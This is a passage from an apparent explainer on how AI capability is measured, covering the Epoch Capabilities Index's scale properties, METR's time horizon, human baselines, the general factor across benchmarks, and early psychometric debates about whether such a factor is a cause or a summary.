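The calculation also assumes that log-odds can be added along a chain. If the linking model is unusually good at the kind of task in the hard benchmark, a different linking model would give a different gap. Hamilton and colleagues proved that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, which is the same problem. Plenty of overlap makes the result depend less on any one chain, but models with different strengths still won't fit one number exactly.

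### Order, equal intervals and ratios

Epoch AI describes the index as linear and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Distinguishing three kinds of scale helps in judging this claim. An ordinal scale shows only order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so one rise can be twice as large as another. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

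The index is not a ratio scale, so percentage differences between its scores aren't meaningful. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5's 2.65 is 46% higher than the 1.81 of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Comparisons between gaps in scores stay the same when the zero or the unit changes, as they do when temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

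Other transformations change the gaps and still fit the data just as well. Take a set of benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.1. Give each model a strength s = e^((C − 130)/10) and each benchmark a hardness h = e^((D − 130)/10). The formula for the expected score becomes

expected score = s / (s + h),

and every prediction stays exactly the same. Models at 130, 140 and 150 on the index have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The index puts the same distance between 130 and 140 as between 140 and 150, but measured in strength the upper gap is nearly three times as large. No benchmark result can decide between the two scales, because they never disagree about a result. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the psychometrician Frederic Lord's work from 1975 for the general rule: any transformation of the abilities that keeps their order gives an equally valid model.

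Some researchers mentioned in the same paper defend interval or ratio scales. They think it is meaningful to say that one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are twice another's. Log-odds would then be a natural unit, and index points would correspond to it if every benchmark had the same slope, because ten points would multiply the odds by the same factor on each. On the actual index the slopes differ, so ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

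### The objection to equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in the essay *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. The essay starts from claims people want to make, such as "This release was a bigger leap than the last one" and "progress is speeding up." These claims compare the sizes of gaps, so they need an interval scale.

Lewis then argues that the index's intervals are assumed rather than measured. The index converts scores into capability with a logistic curve, and the shape of that curve determines how much capability each rise in score is worth. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three.

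Ho and colleagues also tried a curve in which the score rises in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100% and is flat beyond that, and it fit about as well. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and both typically missed a score by about 10 percentage points. The two curves imply very different gains in capability for the same gain in score. Going from 88% to 98% takes as much capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but nearly five times as much on the logistic curve. The test shows that the available scores are too noisy to tell the curves apart.

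The index also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. The fit relies on this assumption to separate improvement in the models from changes in the benchmarks. Lewis doubts the assumption, and without it the data would determine only the order of the models.

Benchmarks change in response to the models. People design new ones to separate current models, and a test that every model passes or fails soon falls out of use. If new tests concentrate on coding and maths because new models are improving quickly there, the fit can show that improvement as a rise in general capability. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, since better test design could also produce the sharper separation. Any such distortion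 matters most for claims that progress has accelerated.

Even on a perfect interval scale for passing benchmarks, equal gains might not be equal gains in what people care about. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions may gain little when the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, because a pharmacist still has to check everything, but it may gain a great deal when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99%. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. It still treats a change in the trend's slope as progress speeding up or slowing down, the kind of claim Lewis rejects.

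### What survives the objection

Relabelling the scale never changes the order of the models. Fitting a different curve might swap two models that are close together, but it would be unlikely to put GPT-4 above GPT-5 or GPT-5 above Claude Fable 5.2. The broad upward trend also stays the same. Lewis replaced every index score with the model's rank, which removes all information about the size of the gaps between models, and found that the ranks and scores had a correlation of about 0.97. A chart of the ranks over time looks much like a chart of the index. The exact curve therefore makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether models have improved steadily over several years.

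Two scales can have a correlation of 0.97 even when equal gaps on one are very unequal on the other. Suppose 100 models are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 on some scale, and someone squares each number. The order stays the same, and the old and new numbers have a correlation of 0.97. But the lowest tenth of the old scale now takes up 1% of the new one, and the highest tenth takes up 19%.

The high correlation also implies that the models' index scores are fairly evenly spaced, because ranks are evenly spaced by definition. Ranks can still be a poor measure of progress, because a company that releases ten slightly different models adds ten places to the ranking without improving much.

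The index can still describe gaps if the reader converts them back into scores. For example, later results can disprove the prediction that Fable 5.2 should beat Astra by 12 percentage points on a benchmark of a given difficulty and slope. Saying that Fable 5.2 is "five points more capable" adds only a claim about units that the scores can't support.

### METR's time horizon

Human working time is a more familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes.

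Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at these figures. It has 228 software tasks, each with a program that checks the result. Several engineers attempt each task, usually about four, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's value instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits

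log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

for each model. The success rate is 50% where the log-odds are zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is a/b. The formula can then take the form

log-odds of success = b × (log₂(time horizon) − log₂(human time)).

This matches the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the human time as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulties here come from timing people, while Epoch AI infers them from models' scores. Timing people gives a unit that anyone can understand, but it limits the measure to tasks that someone has timed, whereas the index can combine many existing benchmarks.

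The time horizon grows exponentially with capability on the logarithmic scale, so a straight line on a chart of capability becomes an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. If the five-point rule held everywhere, the two scales would compare as follows.

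| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, relative to a model at 130 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

A model that rises from 150 to 170 on ECI gains as many points as one that rises from 130 to 150, but 16 times as many hours. The close fit between the measures shows that one is roughly the exponential of the other, but not whether progress is steady or exponential.

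Hours form a ratio scale, so a time horizon of ten hours is twice one of five, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two versions would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, which would make the logarithm of the time horizon a better measure of capability. The choice of scale depends on its use, and an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably prefer hours.

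Even on the logarithmic scale, the steps may be unequal. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved rather than straight, which predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding is easier to defend than a claim about ten ECI points, because if models succeed about as often on 30-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones, the two are about equally difficult for them on any scale that keeps the order.

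The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the times were off in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their ratios. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, and the available data can't rule this out.

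Long tasks are also scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. The lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated suite has much longer tasks and that GPT-6 Astra can finish some that take a person about a working week. Models still fell short of people on open-ended work that called for judgment.

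### Placing people on the index

Human scores could also give the index a familiar reference point. In 2026 researchers rebuilt it, adding nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Because every slope in the formula is positive, it predicts that a test-taker with a higher capability will score higher on every benchmark. But most people score close to 100% on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA benchmark, while many models do the opposite. A single capability number per test-taker cannot account for both results.

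To fit people and models on one scale, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people. The fitted human levels therefore describe how people compare with models only on the remaining tests. The comparison would have favoured people if it had included the omitted puzzles, and models if it had included more science questions.

Expert scores also need careful interpretation. On GPQA Diamond, a harder part of GPQA, skilled generalists scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Experts in the relevant field scored 81%, and the best model 95%. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. Questions that most specialists get wrong probably reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research in it, so a model that beats the experts' score is not necessarily a better chemist.

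Limited overlap in who took which tests also makes the human levels uncertain. The researchers had scores for only about 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. People without special skills had mostly taken tests that people find easy, and experts had mostly taken hard ones, so few scores linked the two groups. The researchers therefore imposed a partial order on the human groups, requiring, for example, that experts be at least as capable as skilled generalists and committees at least as capable as their members. This is reasonable, but it means the order of those groups was assumed rather than measured.

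They also tried a version with four separate skills instead of one. It placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge and below the experts at abstract puzzles. Of ten runs of this fit, six placed the human groups one way and four placed them another way that described the scores equally well. The choice between these placements shifted the forecast dates at which models would overtake people by a few months to years.

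More human scores would narrow these ranges, but people and models still wouldn't be straightforward to compare. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lists invariance across groups among the conditions for treating an ability estimate as a common measure. Invariance means that a question is equally difficult for members of either group who have the same ability. Abstract puzzles and science questions fail this condition when the groups are people and language models. Anyone who says that a model has passed "expert level" on the index should therefore name the benchmarks on which it passed.

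## The general factor: how much of benchmark performance one dimension captures

Language models resemble one another more closely than they resemble people. A model that does well on coding benchmarks usually does well on maths and science too, which makes a single index more plausible when it covers only models. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for the largest shared part of the differences in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation across tests in people. For language models, published figures range from about 50% to more than 90%.

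### Correlations and shares of variance

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose researchers give many models two coding tests and two maths tests and find these correlations.

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
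| Maths 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Tests of the same subject agree more than tests of different subjects, but every correlation is positive.

Researchers usually standardize the scores first, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the four tests have a total variance of 4. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here it gives every test a weight of one half. Its variance is a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the table, or 12/4 = 3, which is 75% of the total variance.

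The second component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. It adds half of each coding score and subtracts half of each maths score, so it is high for models that are better at coding than at maths. It accounts for 15% of the variance. The last two components separate the two tests within each subject, and each accounts for 5%.

If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

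(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

Twelve tests with correlations of 0.8 give 82%. When the correlations differ and r is their average, the share is at least this large.

### Factors, and how many to keep

A principal component mixes what the tests have in common with what is peculiar to each. Factor analysis separates the two by assuming that

score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test.

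The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and each additional factor adds its own term. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, ignoring the quirks of wording or format that affect a single benchmark's scores.

Suppose each test in the example shares 80% of its variance with the others and the remaining 20% is specific to it. The shared variance adds up to 3.2, and two factors reproduce every correlation in the table exactly. The first factor accounts for 2.8, which is 70% of the total variance but 88% of the shared variance. The same table of correlations can therefore give 70%, 75% or 88%, depending on the method and on which variance the researcher divides by.

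Even unrelated tests have a largest component, because their scores usually correlate at least slightly by chance. To account for this, researchers use parallel analysis, which compares the real components with those from many tables of random scores for the same number of models and tests. They keep a real component only if it is larger than the component of the same rank in 95% of the random tables.

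Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied parallel analysis to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only the first component exceeded its random threshold, with a variance of 9.53 against 1.79. The second had a variance of 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57. A component below its threshold may still be real, because small patterns are hard to tell from chance in small samples. Kearns applied the same method to 4,395 models scored on 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, and it supported five factors.

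### What researchers have measured

An early study, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) lists them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor among 591 models on 12 tests. Krakauer gives its share of the variance as 66%, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85%. According to Zhu, the average correlation between those tests was 0.73, which implies that the first principal component explains at least 75% of the variance. The 66% figure is probably a narrower measure, such as the general factor's share when the variance due to more specific factors is counted separately.

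Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, using a set in which every pair shared at least five models. The median correlation between models' ranks was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, found that the first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on most of the main benchmarks.

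Two other studies used the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model on the same tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means the factor accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark. Zhu used the July 2026 version of the same leaderboard, so the two results are not independent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and looked for subsets with no missing scores.

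| Source | Models | Tests | First dimension | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | with at least 8 scores each | created since 2023 | component, gaps filled in | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | factor, share of total variance | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | component | 79% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | factor, share of shared variance | 74.5% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | component | 78% |
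| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | component | 90% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | component | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another dataset, in which up to three components passed parallel analysis.

Not every set of benchmarks has a dominant first dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight indicators from safety benchmarks. The average correlation between them is only 0.10, and some correlations are negative. Standard criteria disagree about whether to keep two or three dimensions, but one is not enough. A model's score on one of these safety tests is therefore a poor guide to its scores on the others.

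### Why the percentages differ

Part of the disagreement comes from release dates. Suppose twelve skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, but the next year's models score four standard deviations higher on all of them. With equal numbers of models from both years, any two skills have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component captures 82% of the variance. A high share can arise just because newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI's data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

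Researchers can remove the trend over time by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what is left. Krakauer's first component then dropped from 90% to 77%. Zhu's first factor dropped from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. One dimension still passed parallel analysis in both studies, so the trend doesn't fully explain the general factor. Large and small models released on the same day also differ in general strength. Kearns found that the dominant factor closely followed model size. Zhu found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

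Easy and hard tests can also seem to measure different abilities when they don't. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on a mock version of AIME, a much harder maths competition. Progress before GPT-4 showed up mostly on GSM8K, and progress since then mostly on AIME. The relationship between the two scores is therefore nonlinear, and ordinary correlations miss part of it. When Zhu used ranks instead of raw scores, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, and a logistic transformation raised it to 91.8%. Saturation can lower the first factor's share, the opposite of the effect of release dates, because once every model scores close to 100%, much of the remaining variation is noise.

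Analysts must also choose how to handle missing scores. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from five similar models. This can strengthen the general pattern, because the filled-in scores come from models that did similarly well elsewhere. It can also weaken the pattern, because many models get nearly the same value on a benchmark with only a few real scores. The correlations Epoch AI found between benchmarks with enough models in common would imply that the first component explains roughly 75% of the variance, well above the half it found in the larger, less complete dataset.

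Using only complete data avoids guessing missing scores but leaves few models. In one of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's subsets, with 13 benchmarks and six models, two components account for 96% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six models can produce at most five components.

The choice of benchmarks affects the size of the general factor most when a test is unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a puzzle test that required completing a pattern of images. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a set with many such tests could have a much smaller general factor than one made up of coding, maths and science questions.

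### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were building larger models in much the same way, and fell once they began to specialize. The evidence comes from separate analyses of models released in successive periods. The five tests cover general knowledge, two levels of maths, coding, and science (GPQA Diamond).

| Release period | Four tests | Five tests |
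|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 64% (4 models) | not available |

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%, but the last period includes only four models. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models and four tests, random scores gave a first component above 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The second component's variance above 1, which Krakauer also cites, is unsurprising because four models can produce at most three components, whose variances must add up to 4. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models.

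The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests has better support, although each figure still comes from only seven models. Krakauer attributes it to real divergence between models, because models released within six months of each other show almost no trend over time. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and a wider range of models raises correlations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ on the easier tests. Zhu's figure of 79% for models on a 2026 leaderboard comes from different tests, but it doesn't suggest that the general factor has kept shrinking.

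Adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-test data changed the weights in the first component less than Krakauer's name for the change, "the Great Rotation", suggests. The weights shifted by 6.4 degrees, so the old and new sets have a cosine of 0.994 and would rank most models almost identically.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the first component is close to an average of the five scores, and a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. If the five remainders vary equally, their correlations must average exactly −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

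### The Claude dimension

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which it named "Claudiness", was only borderline by parallel analysis. It gave high positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

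Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in a partly overlapping set of scores. Their second component contrasts coding and work with long documents with competition maths and web search. Four of its top five models are versions of Claude, but the bottom five include several very small models as well as GPT-5.4, so the component doesn't simply separate Anthropic's models from OpenAI's.

The separate index scores for maths and software engineering are a more direct check. Epoch AI calculates them by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the maths or software benchmarks alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, May 2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude. The method fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their general scores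 in every subject, so the scores can't show a strength or weakness in either model. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weak at maths, the scores understate the weakness of other Claude models near it on the scale.

The maths gap was already closing with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose maths scores were within one point of their general scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* then reported that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. A component that separates companies in one year's data can be out of date the next, so recent maths scores are a better guide to whether Claude is good at maths.

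### Whether more dimensions predict better

Parallel analysis tests whether a dimension is larger than chance would produce. A buyer may care more about whether the dimension helps predict a score that nobody has measured yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their dataset and predicted them from the rest. Two dimensions gave the lowest error, and adding more increased the error. Their final method, which gives each model an overall level and two further numbers, had a median error of 4.6 percentage points, but a few errors were very large.

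Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors clearly did better than the average with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. The same factors also helped predict the academic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

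A few dimensions also seem to be enough to describe ratings from pairwise comparisons. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) fits separate ratings for each category of task and finds that three components account for about 95% of the resulting table of ratings.

The study that added groups of people to the Epoch index tested a version with four abilities. Each benchmark has a positive weight for every ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks using tools, and older question-answering tests.

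The researchers compared the versions by estimating how well each would predict a score left out of the fit. For each version, they summed the log probability densities it assigned to the left-out scores. The four-ability version beat the single index by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33, and beat a three-ability version by about 190. Most of the gain over the single index came from the extra abilities, because the four-ability version's added assumptions about which human groups are stronger and about steady improvement within model families contributed only about 107 units.

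This is strong evidence that one number misses something in the data, but it probably exaggerates how much a version with more abilities would help with a new model. The researchers treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. When they left out one setting's score on a benchmark, the fit could still include a nearly identical score from another setting on the same benchmark, and a version with more abilities can make better use of such scores.

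The evidence for these particular four abilities is also weaker than the evidence that there is more than one. The average model had only about six scores, and repeated fits without the extra assumptions produced different sets of abilities. No current leading model had scores on the older question-answering tests, so these models' positions on the ability those tests measure come from the assumptions.

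### Large errors behind a high share

A model's residual on a benchmark is its actual score minus the score predicted from its general level. Epoch AI has published index scores and individual benchmark results for models released up to September 2025, including these.

| Model and setting | Index | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, without extended thinking | 138.6 | 40% | 6% |
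| o3-mini, medium effort | 138.6 | 64% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 138.6 | 73% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 144.1 | 87% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 146.2 | not listed | 10% |

Twelve model settings in the full data have a Mock AIME result and an index score within one point of 138.6. They average 56% on Mock AIME. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking scored about 16 points below that average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 17 points above it. The six Claude settings average 46%, and the other six average 65%. Extended thinking raised Opus 4.1's index score by two points and its Mock AIME score by 29.

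Errors this large are compatible with a high share of variance. Across all of the roughly 85 settings with a Mock AIME result, scores run from 1% to 91%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Among the twelve similar settings, the standard deviation is about 12 points. Shares compare squares, and 12² is only 17% of 29², so an index with errors of that size everywhere would still account for more than 80% of the variance. In general,

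typical error = √(1 − share) × standard deviation of the scores.

A 75% share leaves errors half as large as the original spread, and a 90% share leaves errors about a third as large.

The published shares are also averages over many tests. If nineteen benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with one another and a twentieth is uncorrelated with all of them, the first component still accounts for 77% of the total variance but carries no information about the twentieth. The differences among real benchmarks are less extreme, but their rank correlations with the Epoch index still range from 0.46 to 0.96, even though the index includes each of them.

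Specialized models are especially hard to judge from an overall score. Epoch AI warns that they may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own field. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model, and Falcon-40B, a general-purpose model, both have index scores of about 104, but on GSM8K's school maths problems Qwen2.5-Coder scored 66% and Falcon-40B scored 25%.

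## Cause or summary: what a general factor can and cannot show

A large general factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why. One ability may affect every score, or the factor may only summarize the scores, as a cost-of-living index summarizes prices without causing them. If one ability affects every score, a model's general level should also predict its results on tests unlike any it has taken. That isn't assured if the factor is only a summary. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether a general factor is a cause or a summary, and many of their arguments apply equally to language models.

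### One ability behind every test

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared children's school marks with their musical talent and their ability to tell similar tones apart. These are the correlations at one school.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
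| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

The numbers almost always shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as a sign that all six activities draw on one ability. If they have nothing else in common, then

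correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second.

This can be checked with any four tests. There are three ways to split them into two pairs, and each split gives two correlations, one within each pair. If a single general factor explains the correlations, multiplying the two should give the same result for every split, because the result is the product of the four loadings. For classics, French, English and maths, the three results are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close. The invented coding and maths tests in the previous section fail the check, with 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36, because tests of the same subject share something beyond the general factor.

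Measurement error lowers correlations, so Spearman devised a correction for it. At a village school, ratings of intelligence and tests of the senses correlated at 0.38 on average. But the two kinds of intelligence rating correlated at only 0.55 with each other, and the three sensory tests averaged only 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1. Spearman concluded that what the intelligence ratings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. Closely related subjects were an exception. The same calculation for two Latin marks and two French marks gave 0.86, so each language also involved something of its own. Spearman attributed everything else to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for an explanation other than a single function.

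### Many small abilities that overlap

Suppose four tests depend on four small, unrelated abilities, P, Q, R and S, which vary equally across test-takers. Each test's score is the sum of three of these abilities.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Test 2 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Test 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Test 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so every correlation is 2/3. A single factor with a loading of 0.82 on each test reproduces all six correlations exactly, and the first principal component accounts for 75% of the variance. Yet no ability affects all four tests. Someone who improves only at P will do better on tests 2, 3 and 4 but not on test 1, whereas improving an ability common to all four tests would raise every score. Both cases produce the same correlations, so telling them apart requires changing an ability and seeing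 which scores change.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, made this argument with 145 dice and ten imaginary tests. Each die stood for a small ability. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards between two and five tests, so none came close to counting towards all ten. A boy's score on a test was the total of its dice. If two tests use x and y dice and have c of them in common, their correlation is

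c / √(x × y).

One test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they shared five, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.244. Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, in the form of 19 dice common to all of them. The same pair then had a correlation of 0.236. Across all the pairs, the two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell them apart.

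Thomson and some students then threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys. Spearman's test for a general factor compared the columns of the correlation table, and a perfect hierarchy would give a result of 1. The results for the dice scores averaged 1.04, so they passed the test. Thomson concluded only that the mathematics left the existence of general ability "an entirely open question".

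Thomson had chosen which dice the tests shared in order to produce a hierarchy, but a later version of the theory needs no such arrangement. As Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of g's*, it supposes that the mind contains a large pool of N small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random share of them. If one test uses a share p₁ and another a share p₂, they should have about p₁ × p₂ × N bonds in common. Putting this into the dice formula gives

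correlation = √(p₁ × p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂.

This is the formula for a single factor, with √p as each test's loading. For example, tests that use 64% and 36% of the pool have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Tredoux, defending Spearman, objects that a bond which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so the theory only divides the general factor into pieces. This fairly describes the random version, but not the dice or the four-ability example, where no ability helps with every test. The pieces also matter in practice if someone can improve them one at a time.

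### Separate abilities and mutual help

Thurstone (1934) objected in *The Vectors of Mind* that the number of factors is partly a choice. For example, one description of the correlations between the invented coding and maths tests uses a general factor, with a loading of 0.84 on every test, and a second factor, with loadings of 0.32 on the coding tests and −0.32 on the maths tests. Another uses only a coding ability and a maths ability, which have a correlation of 0.75. Both descriptions reproduce the whole table exactly, apart from rounding. Thurstone compared this to describing a moving object's acceleration as the effect of one force or of several.

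The general factor also depends on which tests are used. Thurstone pointed out that a researcher can assemble several groups of tests, each with a single common factor, yet need more than one factor for a mixture of tests from all the groups. The statistics don't show which group's factor should be called "general". Thurstone preferred to look for separate abilities, such as verbal and arithmetical skill, and later searched for them in eighth-grade children in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone, 1941). But he accepted that all mental tests correlate positively with one another, so one factor can always be made to stand out.

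A newer theory, mutualism, explains the correlations without any ability that several tests share. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities help one another develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Each ability grows until it reaches a limit, which depends on its own resources and on how far the other abilities have developed. With two abilities, growth stops where

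x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁.

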